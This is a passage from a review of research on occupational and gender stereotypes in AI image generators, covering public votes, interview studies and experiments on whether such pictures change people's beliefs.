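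One of the funded projects, Inclusive.AI, took up that question. *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 177 people. (A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that makes decisions through online votes recorded on a blockchain.) Of the participants, 102 were from Global South countries such as Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria, and 75 were blind people living in the United States.

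Participants started with a picture DALL·E made for the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO". A chatbot asked whether they would want it presented differently, and they discussed it in a forum. They then divided voting tokens among four options. Sharma, Kwon and colleagues report in *Inclusive.AI*, an earlier report on the project, that these options came from participants' own discussions. The table averages the results over four versions of the vote.

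| Option | Global South participants | Blind participants in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the current model | 13% | 10% |
| Use additional information about the user | 21% | 22% |
| Track and apply the user's preferences | 32% | 34% |
| Add flags or tags to requests | 24% | 33% |

The published averages add up to less than 100%, perhaps because some participants didn't spend all their tokens. An even split would have given each option 25%, so the current model did badly. But the proposal was titled "Update Current AI Model" and followed a discussion about stereotypes, so the framing favored changing the model.

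None of the options mentions women, men or proportions. The three alternatives all let the generator learn what a particular user wants, so they come closest to user choice. Nobody could vote for proportional depiction, random variation, hidden traits or refusal, so the result doesn't show how people would rank the main designs.

The voting rule also affected the result. Some participants ranked the options, while others used quadratic voting, in which casting n votes for an option uses n² tokens, so each additional vote for the same option takes more tokens than the last. Among Global South participants, the option of using additional information about the user got 27% of the tokens under ranking but 15% under quadratic voting. A company that consulted the public this way could shift the outcome by choosing one rule over the other.

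In the discussions, participants in both groups accepted a stereotype when it matched the majority of workers. One from the Global South thought the picture was right because practically all the nurses in their country were women. An American said that 86% of nurses were women, but also wanted several pictures to choose from. A few participants put representation ahead of statistical accuracy.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the Americans were less tolerant of nurses being shown as women by default, which is hard to reconcile with the American who defended that default. They also report that Global South participants welcomed a middle ground between varied and common depictions, while Americans wanted pictures to be either accurate or labelled as inaccurate. All the Americans in the study were blind, so nationality may not explain the difference.

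Some participants worried that tailoring images to each user would expose people to fewer cultures or misuse their personal data, but tracking users' preferences still got the most tokens overall. Others had concerns that no target distribution would fix. For example, one Global South participant found it odd that the nurse stood so close to the CEO.

### Less stereotyped, but hardly more popular

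The interview study *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* tested reactions to rewritten prompts more directly. The researchers began with 100 plain prompts, 33 for occupations and the rest for nationalities and adjectives. DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core each made four images per prompt.

GPT-4o then went through a checklist for the pictures. For occupations, it looked for stereotypes in nine things: gender, race, age, physical traits, expression, gesture, clothing, background and props. The stereotype score is

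score = items with a stereotype / items on the checklist

GPT-4o also rewrote the prompts, following instructions to reduce stereotypes while keeping the user's meaning. For example, "A photo of a Bangladeshi person" became a request for a confident, smartly dressed Bangladeshi person in a city. For occupations, the average score fell from 0.35 to 0.11, or from about three of the nine items to about one.

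But only two of the nine items are gender and race, so a picture can score much better without showing a different kind of person. After the rewriting, the pictures of "a musician" still showed a Black man with a guitar, now at a public concert instead of alone in a studio. Every dietitian still looked like a woman. The pictures of "a CEO" changed more, from a commanding white man to a diverse group around a conference table.

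GPT-4o both rewrote the prompts and scored the results, which could make the method look more effective than it is. However, two of the researchers checked 90 sets of pictures and agreed with about 88% of GPT-4o's labels on average.

The researchers then interviewed 17 people in the United States, recruited through Reddit. Each compared the original and rewritten pictures for nine prompts, which gave 153 comparisons.

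| Preferred pictures | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From the rewritten prompt | 72 | 47% |
| From the original prompt | 66 | 43% |
| Similar or undecided | 15 | 10% |

A gap of six comparisons is too small to show a preference either way. The rewriting method therefore made the pictures little or no more popular, even though it cut the stereotype score by more than half for every type of prompt. The study pools all three types of prompt, so the result for occupations alone might differ.

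The comparison also doesn't isolate gender or race. The rewritten pictures often showed several people where the prompt asked for one, in more casual clothes and a different setting. Someone who chose the original pictures of a CEO may have wanted a portrait of one person and not cared whether that person was a white man.

### Why the familiar picture feels right

One participant expected to see a scientist in a large white coat and huge glasses, concentrating on an experiment, and said he was partly thinking of his roommate, a physics student. Another pictured a manager in business clothes, at a computer or in a meeting. Participants rarely mentioned gender when they described what they expected, but both of these descriptions used male pronouns for the worker.

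These descriptions help explain why people who valued diversity often found the stereotyped pictures closer to what they had in mind. A white coat or a desk shows which job the person does, and the rewriting removed some of those cues along with the stereotypes. For "a felon", it cut the score from 0.77 to 0.33, but the researchers thought the new pictures had drifted from the prompt. They also point out that some cues, such as a sushi chef's traditional clothes, do no harm.

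Users can prefer images that differ from what they expected. One participant said that the first pictures of "a beautiful person", which followed Western beauty norms, fitted his idea of beauty. He hadn't expected variety, but when he compared these pictures with the rewritten set, which showed several ethnicities and genders, he called the rewritten set better. Most users of an image generator see only one version, so they never make that comparison.

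A developer could try to satisfy both wishes by changing only the scientist and keeping the coat and the laboratory. The interviews didn't test such images. If people liked them as much as the originals, that would mean they object to losing those cues rather than to seeing a different person in the job.

### Votes on five generators

For *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) collected votes on pictures of 151 occupations. Visitors to their website chose English or German and saw a prompt with up to four pictures from each of two unnamed generators. They then voted for the better generator, a tie or "both are bad" on each of bias, image quality and fit to the prompt. The site collected 1,377 votes from 459 comparisons in a month.

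The researchers turned the votes into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. On the usual scale, the chance that generator A beats generator B, leaving ties aside, is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. The table gives the ratings for English prompts, along with the share of faces that a classifier labelled white. All five generators are now old.

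| Generator | Bias rating | Quality rating | Prompt rating | White faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney 6.1 | 1061 | 1075 | 1033 | 70% |
| DALL·E 3 | 1050 | 804 | 922 | 43% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 1033 | 990 | 1059 | 68% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 954 | 1189 | 1011 | 87% |
| Playground 2.5 | 902 | 942 | 974 | 91% |

A higher bias rating means voters saw less bias. Voters generally saw more bias in generators that drew more white faces. The two generators with the most white faces came last, and Midjourney's lead over DALL·E 3 was small, giving it only a 52% chance of winning a contest between them. In the German vote, where the shares of white faces differed much more, DALL·E 3 won clearly. It drew 46% of faces as white, compared with 81% to 97% for the other three generators.

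Klassert and colleagues also measured bias as the average distance from equal shares, and DALL·E 3 did best on that measure for both gender and ethnicity. Voters' good bias ratings for the model fit that result. But voters were supposed to compare the mix of people with society's expectations rather than with equal shares. A voter who expects most nurses to be women could reasonably see no bias in four female nurses, although the automated measure would give that set the worst possible score.

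Unusually, FLUX.1-dev drew more women than men, but voters still ranked it second to last on bias. The researchers infer that voters don't care which gender a generator favours. This inference is weak because the high share of white faces explains the low rating just as well.

Automated scores matched people's judgments less closely on quality. DALL·E 3 ranked first on FID, a standard measure that compares generated pictures with a collection of real ones, but voters ranked it last in both languages.

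The size of the gaps matters for a company that hopes users will reward it for varied pictures. By the English ratings, DALL·E 3 would beat FLUX.1-dev on bias about 63% of the time, but FLUX.1-dev would win on quality about 90% of the time. The voters judged each criterion separately, whereas a user choosing a generator would have to decide which mattered more.

There were only about 25 English contests for each pair of generators, so small differences in rating mean little. The site collected no personal information, so nobody can tell whether women or Black voters judged the pictures differently.

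### Seeing people like oneself

That gap matters because people may react differently when a picture is supposed to show someone like them. *I don't see myself represented here at all* includes interviews with 14 Stable Diffusion users from 12 countries. Each looked at two sets of 50 pictures, made from prompts that named their nationality, gender or both. The prompts weren't about jobs, but the interviews show what it is like to be left out of a generator's default images.

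A British woman expected images of "a person" from the United Kingdom to show roughly as many women as men, but she saw mostly men. A Canadian man of Asian descent found nobody he identified with in either of his sets of images and called the result "pretty sad". A Bangladeshi woman saw no women in the images of "a person" from her country. When the prompt specified a woman, she considered the images fairly accurate, but none resembled people from her Indigenous community.

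Several of these users asked for less than equal representation. The Bangladeshi woman said she understood that her community was small, but was disappointed that it did not appear in any of the 50 pictures. A man from an Indian city accepted that most pictures showed rural people, since most Indians live in the countryside, but had hoped for one or two of someone like him.

Proportional depiction would often satisfy that wish, but it can still leave out a small group, as with Black chief executives in sets of four pictures. Even in sets of 50 pictures, a group that makes up 2% of the population would be missing from about 36% of the sets. A user from such a group could therefore feel erased by a generator that matched the population exactly.

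Naming the trait didn't always satisfy users either. The three nonbinary participants felt that the pictures portrayed nonbinary people poorly, and one described the figures as "women-lite". When the researchers compared the pictures, the nonbinary figures did resemble Stable Diffusion's women much more than its men.

In another part of the study, 133 crowdworkers each chose 20 of 50 pictures of "a person" and arranged them by how well the pictures matched their expectations. The researchers also calculated how typical each picture was, meaning how similar it was to the other 49. Four of the five most typical pictures were each chosen by only 31 to 39 crowdworkers, compared with about 53 expected by chance. The picture that crowdworkers most often placed near the top was only the 40th most typical.

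The centre of the model's output didn't match what people expected to see, which is a problem for typical-case depiction if a company uses that output to define what is typical. However, the measure compares whole pictures, so lighting or pose could explain part of the mismatch. Both parts of the study used Stable Diffusion 2.1, which is long out of date.

### The work of correcting a default

When an image generator's default is wrong, the user has to correct it. To study how users do this, de Groote and Riccio watched ten artists and other creative workers use Stable Diffusion 3 for *Artists' Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*. Each participant described a picture they had in mind, then tried up to ten times to generate it while thinking aloud.

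One participant wanted a female AI researcher and kept getting a polished young white woman who seemed to be posing for an advertisement. She compared the process to "correcting a kid". Another wanted a café owner who looked tired after a long shift, but the generator produced smiling café owners. Almost all participants had to work by trial and error, adding and deleting words after each result.

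Correcting one stereotype sometimes produced another. When the first participant asked for a Japanese researcher, the image changed from a bright office to one with darkness outside, which she read as a reference to overwork in Japan. When the prompt described the café owner as tired and blonde, she still tended to smile and pose, but when it described her as Gambian or Latin American, she looked serious and busy.

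Users may change a request before generating any image because they fear a bad result. One filmmaker wanted to portray an Islamic religious figure respectfully, but feared that the generator would turn the figure into a caricature. He avoided naming the figure and settled on a safer scene of a man with a camel. An audit of finished images would miss this loss because he never sent the original request.

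The generator sometimes pleasantly surprised people. It drew a café owner as a woman by default, and it gave one participant a picture of two men kissing when he had expected it to block the request. But the men were nearly naked, while a straight couple in the same situation wore clothes.

The study shows what extra work users do but doesn't measure how common it is. De Groote and Riccio asked participants to choose subjects they expected the generator to stereotype or censor. The website also started afresh with every prompt, so participants couldn't keep a good picture and change one detail, as users of some newer tools can. The study had no comparison group working on easier subjects, so it cannot show how many of the attempts were due to stereotypes and how many to ordinary difficulties with prompts.

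### Blocked pictures and hidden changes

Stable Diffusion's safety filter replaces pictures that it classifies as sexual with black squares. In the interviews about the program, three women, from Mexico, Egypt and Venezuela, asked about the black squares in their sets. They were angry when they learned the reason, and angrier when they heard that only a few prompts had this problem.

None of the prompts asked for anything sexual, but 8 of the 50 pictures for "a woman from Venezuela" were black. The Venezuelan participant said she was "too mad to talk" and needed a few minutes before she could continue.

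The women were mainly angry at what the model had drawn, not at the filter for hiding it. The Mexican participant complained that some of the remaining pictures were still sexualised. A weaker filter would have shown her more such pictures, and a stronger one would have left more black squares. She needed a model that drew clothed women. People may react differently when a chatbot politely declines a prompt, because they then have no reason to think that the model drew something offensive.

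Reactions to hidden prompt changes are harder to judge from these studies. The 17 interview participants learned only at the end that the pictures were AI-generated and that a language model had rewritten some of the prompts. Their nearly even split over the resulting pictures therefore doesn't show how they would feel about the rewriting being hidden. The anger at Gemini in 2024 doesn't settle the question, because its pictures were also historically false.

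Rewriting prompts can also help users without their knowledge. DALL·E 3 ranked first for fit to the prompt in the German votes and last in the English ones. Klassert and colleagues credit the German result to its rewriting step, which translates German prompts into English and adds detail. English prompts needed no translation, and the added detail may have made the pictures match them less closely. Neither explanation is confirmed, since nobody compared DALL·E 3 with and without the rewriting.

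An explanation could make a change or a refusal easier to accept. Some Inclusive.AI participants asked for a description of each picture and the reasons behind it, partly to see what to change. Penn State's summary of the project, *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools*, also describes letting users challenge a picture and suggest improvements. The researchers did not test whether explanations changed anyone's reaction.

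The black squares suggest that an explanation can also backfire. The three women became angrier after the explanation because it revealed that the model sexualised women like them. Users might react better to "We varied the people because your prompt left them open", or it might annoy those who would otherwise not have noticed. To test this, researchers could show all participants the same varied pictures of software developers, tell only half the participants about the rewriting, and compare how much the two groups like the pictures and trust the company. A second version could compare a bare error message with a refusal that gives its reason.

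## Do the images change what people believe?

The usual reason for showing users a mix of people they didn't ask for is that lopsided pictures strengthen stereotypes and varied pictures weaken them. Experiments partly support this claim. Pictures of a job can change what people say about that job a few minutes later, but there is little evidence that they change broader stereotypes.

### A test of quick associations

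Besides asking people which policy they preferred, Sim and colleagues tested whether pictures from an image generator affect the stereotype that brilliant people are men. Across three studies, 1,881 Americans took an implicit association test (IAT), most of them after using the mock generator. Psychologists use such tests because people may hide their prejudices or be unaware of them.

The test measures how quickly people sort words. Words such as "she", "man", "genius" and "outgoing" appear on the screen, and the participant presses one of two keys to put each word in its category: women, men, brilliance or friendliness. In one part of the test, men share a key with brilliance, and women share the other with friendliness. In another part, women share a key with brilliance. The score compares the person's speed in the two parts:

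D = (average time when women share a key with brilliance − average time when men do) / standard deviation of the person's times

Suppose someone takes 850 milliseconds per word when women share the key and 800 when men do, with a standard deviation of 250. Their score is 0.20. A positive score means the person links brilliance with men more readily than with women, and 0 means no difference.

Most groups saw four pictures of each job, and Sim and colleagues varied how many of the four showed the stereotypical gender. The table gives each group's average IAT score.

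| What participants saw | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pictures at all | – | 0.18 | – |
| Objects and animals only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Jobs, all four pictures stereotypical | 0.18 | – | – |
| Jobs, three stereotypical and one chosen at random | 0.15 | – | – |
| Jobs, two women and two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| Jobs, all four counter-stereotypic | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

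In Study 1, only counter-stereotypic pictures clearly changed the score. People who saw them scored lower on average than people who had seen only objects and animals, by 0.29 standard deviations (Cohen's d = 0.29). If you picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen counter-stereotypic pictures would have the lower score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the pictures had no effect. Stereotypical pictures did not raise the score above that of the group who saw objects and animals, and balanced pictures did not lower it.

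The later studies weaken this result. In Study 2, the counter-stereotypic group scored lower than people who had seen no pictures (d = 0.21), but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = .049). The difference from people who had seen objects was smaller (d = 0.13) and could easily be due to chance. In Study 3, the effect disappeared.

Sim and colleagues aren't sure why, but they note that Study 3 ran in February 2025, soon after the US presidential inauguration, when heavy news coverage of diversity programmes and AI may have left people too tired to respond. They did not test this explanation, and a simpler one is that the true effect is small or zero. If the effect were as large as in Study 1, the comparisons with the objects group in both later studies would miss it only about one time in 20. Averaging that comparison over the three studies gives a d of about 0.11, with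 a margin of error of about ±0.12.

The results for subgroups are no firmer. In Study 1, varied pictures seemed to work better on people who often used image generators, but this pattern did not appear in Study 2. In Study 2, they seemed to work better on older people, but this was not true in Study 1.

Sim and colleagues also asked direct questions, such as whether a genius is more likely to be a man. In Study 1, the answers did not clearly differ between groups shown different pictures.

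### Frequent users and sexism

People who used image generators more often also tended to give more sexist answers. In Study 2, the correlation with use was 0.21 for hostile sexism (openly negative attitudes to women), 0.13 for benevolent sexism (patronising attitudes) and 0.19 for the belief that men are more brilliant. The pattern was the same in Study 1.

These correlations can't show that years of stereotypical pictures make people sexist. Sexist people may be more interested in image generators. Men scored higher on hostile sexism in Study 1, and if men also use the tools more, that alone could produce a correlation. Participants reported how often they used the tools, not what pictures they made, so many may rarely have made a picture of a person at work. The correlations are also weak, with the largest accounting for less than 5% of the variation in hostile sexism. Sim and colleagues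 call these results correlational and suggest following users over time.

### Searching for pictures of jobs

Older research on image search found clearer effects. *Representativeness and face-ism*, a paper on gender bias in image search, cites a 2015 study in which search results shifted people's perception of the gender mix in occupations by about 7%.

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (2022), Vlasceanu and Amodio asked 130 participants whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each of four jobs: chandler, draper, peruker (a wig-maker) and lapidary (a gem-cutter). They chose jobs that few Americans know because people already have firm ideas about nurses and engineers. Participants then saw what looked like image search results for each job, with either nine men to every woman or equal numbers, and answered again.

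Participants mostly expected a man at first. After seeing balanced pictures, they named a woman in 58% of their answers, compared with 31% after seeing pictures of mostly men. The pictures of mostly men did not clearly change their original answers, so most of the difference came from the balanced pictures.

Next, participants saw photos of a male and a female applicant and chose one to hire. They chose the woman about 24 percentage points more often for jobs shown with balanced pictures than for jobs shown with pictures of mostly men. Two follow-up experiments, with 137 and 128 people, compared sets of pictures showing 90% men with sets showing 70% women. In the first, each set moved expectations towards the gender it showed more often, so this time pictures of mostly men did make the job seem more male. In the second, the gap in hiring choices was about 33 percentage points.

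These effects are large, but the experiment was designed to produce them. Participants knew almost nothing else about perukers, so the pictures were their best evidence, whereas someone hiring a software developer has a CV and years of other impressions to draw on. Participants also answered within minutes, and their answers didn't affect anyone's employment.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, used more familiar jobs. They divided 423 Americans, from a sample chosen to be nationally representative, into three groups. Participants in two of the groups looked up 22 occupations each. One of these groups searched Google Images and uploaded a picture of each occupation, and the other searched Google News and uploaded a written description. The third, a control group, looked up unrelated things such as apples. After each upload, participants rated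 an occupation on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

The people who searched for images gave ratings that were, on average, 0.06 further from the neutral midpoint than either other group's. That is about three percentage points if participants treated the scale as a share of workers. The difference was much larger for some jobs. For example, the average rating for "model" was −0.32 after text and −0.62 after images. The team had found consistent results in an earlier study with a nearly identical design.

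Participants also took an IAT, this time on whether they linked men with science and women with the liberal arts. The image group scored 0.11 higher than the control group and was still higher three days later. This IAT result is the only sign of a lasting effect in these experiments. The image group did not score clearly higher than the text group (p = .09).

The experiment compared the effects of pictures and text. Everyone who searched for images saw whatever Google returned, so it doesn't show how a more balanced mix of people in the pictures would affect beliefs.

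### Pictures from a generator

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested Stable Diffusion's default output by asking it for headshots of a financial manager. White men appeared in 85% of the pictures, although men of all races make up only 44.3% of US financial managers. The researchers showed 100 people six faces at a time, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. Each person did this 100 times before and 100 times after viewing the generated pictures, which appeared three at a time for 1.5 seconds.

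The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32% to 38%. In a separate group that saw abstract patterns instead, it went from 28% to 27%. The two changes differ by about seven percentage points (d = 0.46), and a follow-up experiment found the same effect. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the effect lasts.

Stereotypical pictures shifted judgements here, although they had no such effect on Sim and colleagues' participants. But "who is most likely" is a question about probability, and participants had just seen a long series of white men with that job title, so some may have taken the pictures as a hint to the right answer.

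In four preregistered experiments, AlDahoul and colleagues showed people six generated pictures and then asked them to estimate real percentages. Two experiments were about jobs. In one, participants saw chefs, dietitians or journalists, either all white or one from each of six racial groups, and estimated what share of people in that job in the United States are white. In the other, they saw accountants, mathematicians or tailors, either all men or half women, and estimated the share of men. In the remaining two, participants estimated what percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards and what percentage of Middle Eastern women cover their heads. For each question, another 135 people answered without seeing any pictures.

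Varied pictures led to lower estimates than no pictures in all four experiments. Lopsided pictures raised the estimates in every experiment except the one on race in jobs. It made no clear difference whether participants thought the pictures came from an AI or an artist. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024), a study of images in popular culture, also reports survey experiments in which inclusive images reduced bias and homogeneous ones could reinforce it.

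A lower estimate isn't always more accurate, though AlDahoul and colleagues describe it as less bias. Only one chef in six was white in the varied set, so someone who took it as a fair sample would put the white share at 17%, which is much too low. Participants also had to label each person's gender and race before giving their estimates, which drew attention to what the researchers were measuring. An ordinary user of an image generator might not notice the mix.

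No study from 2026 appears to have repeated these experiments with pictures from current generators. The closest new evidence comes from studies of text. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), students wrote career recommendations for a person described in a short biography. When a deliberately biased chatbot helped them, the recommended job fitted the stereotype for that person's gender in 71% of essays, compared with 45% in the control group. Career advice from a chatbot is a much more direct influence than a picture, so pictures probably have a smaller effect. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025), an AI suggested character traits for unfamiliar faces, and its suggestions could either amplify or reverse people's gender stereotypes.

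### Why the results differ

The experiments measured different things, and the effects were clearest when the question closely matched what the pictures showed. Vlasceanu and Amodio asked participants about an unfamiliar job they had just seen pictured. Glickman and Sharot asked about a familiar job, but after showing many pictures of that job alone. Sim and colleagues showed pictures of physicists and receptionists, then tested associations with brilliance, which are less directly related to who holds a job.

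The number of pictures could matter too. Sim and colleagues' participants saw 48 pictures of people across 12 jobs. In the stereotypical groups, half of these showed women in jobs such as nursing, so the pictures did not give one consistent message about women. Sim and colleagues suggest that this was too little exposure to strengthen a stereotype people already held. That is possible, but the average score of 0.20 was not at its limit, since scores within the group had a standard deviation of 0.34.

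The experiments give little support to another possible reason, that people treat search results as evidence about the world and generated pictures as inventions. Glickman and Sharot told participants that an AI had made the pictures, and the pictures still had an effect. AlDahoul and colleagues' comparison of labels doesn't settle the question, because an artist's picture is also an invention. A better test would present the same pictures to some people as photographs of real workers and to others as AI output.

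### What the implicit test can show

Psychologists still dispute how reliable the IAT is. Guilbeault and colleagues call their IAT results "suggestive" and rely mainly on the direct ratings, partly because the IAT scores were less stable between their two studies.

An unreliable test adds noise, which makes a small effect harder to detect. Sim and colleagues' failure to find an effect in Study 3 is therefore weaker evidence that pictures have no effect than it would be with a more reliable test. But the noise is no reason to trust the effect in Study 1 over the failure to repeat it.

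A change in the IAT score doesn't necessarily mean a change in belief. The test measures how easily someone associates two ideas, and a person can know a stereotype well without believing it. After looking at images of women as physicists for several minutes, people may associate "woman" with "genius" more easily for a while, even if their beliefs stay the same. That would explain why the score changed in Study 1 but the direct answers did not.

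The score also combines two associations, gender with brilliance and gender with friendliness. The counter-stereotypic pictures showed women as physicists and men as nurses and flight attendants. If the pictures of men made participants link men with friendliness, the score would fall even if nobody came to see women as more brilliant. Earlier research found the link between men and brilliance with several other comparison traits, so friendliness doesn't explain the stereotype. It could still explain part of a change in the score.

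Sim and colleagues cite research in which IAT scores correlate with biased behaviour, but that correlation doesn't show that lowering someone's score for a few minutes makes them behave more fairly. The hiring experiments are more informative about behaviour because they measured a choice, though a hypothetical one.

### What this means for each design

Counter-stereotypic depiction has the best evidence of an effect on implicit bias, but that evidence consists of one clear result, one borderline result and one failure to find an effect. This is weak support for a policy that fewer than 5% of Sim and colleagues' participants wanted.

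Parity and randomisation probably make people expect more variety in the job they have just seen, at least briefly and when they know little about it. They can't be expected to weaken general beliefs about men and women. In both of Sim and colleagues' tests of balanced pictures, the IAT score was slightly higher than after pictures of objects. Varied pictures can also reduce a stereotype while making people less accurate. Someone who learned about pilots from a parity generator would think 50% of them were women, when the actual figure is 9%.

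No experiment appears to have compared pictures that match the workforce with balanced ones for the same familiar job. The sets with 90% men in the hiring experiments come closest, since they resemble a proportional set of pilots. After seeing them, people still expected a man in the job, or expected one more strongly, and they chose the female applicant less often than after seeing balanced sets. For pilots, expecting a man would be correct, but choosing the male applicant for that reason would still be unfair, because the share of women among pilots doesn't show which of two applicants is better. These experiments are the best evidence that proportional pictures could do harm, though they used jobs that participants had barely heard of.

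Whether proportional pictures would strengthen a stereotype also depends on what people already believe. Richter and colleagues' participants underestimated the share of women among CEOs and overestimated it among firefighters, so accurate pictures could make the first job seem less male to them and the second more male. Proportional pictures of software developers would at least give users less reason to think that none are women than pictures that show almost no women.

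Images that show the correct proportions of each group can still be biased in other ways. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) analysed 1.4 million online images and videos and found that the women in them look younger than the men, especially in high-status occupations. Image generators have a similar age bias, which a target for gender alone would not correct.

Hiding traits or refusing to generate an image might avoid adding to a stereotype, but there is no sign that either would reduce one. In Guilbeault and colleagues' experiment, people who read about jobs rated them much as the control group did. But a written description can leave out gender completely, while viewers may still see a man in an obscured figure.

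Letting users choose doesn't remove the generator's influence either, because they can only choose from the pictures it produces. *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments with 2,994 American adults. When more of the available pictures were stereotypical, people were more likely to pick a stereotypical one. Making them aware of the problem led some to avoid stereotypes they considered harmful, but not ones that seemed harmless. A user shown four pictures of male software developers may not consider that a harmful stereotype, and will probably just pick the best picture.
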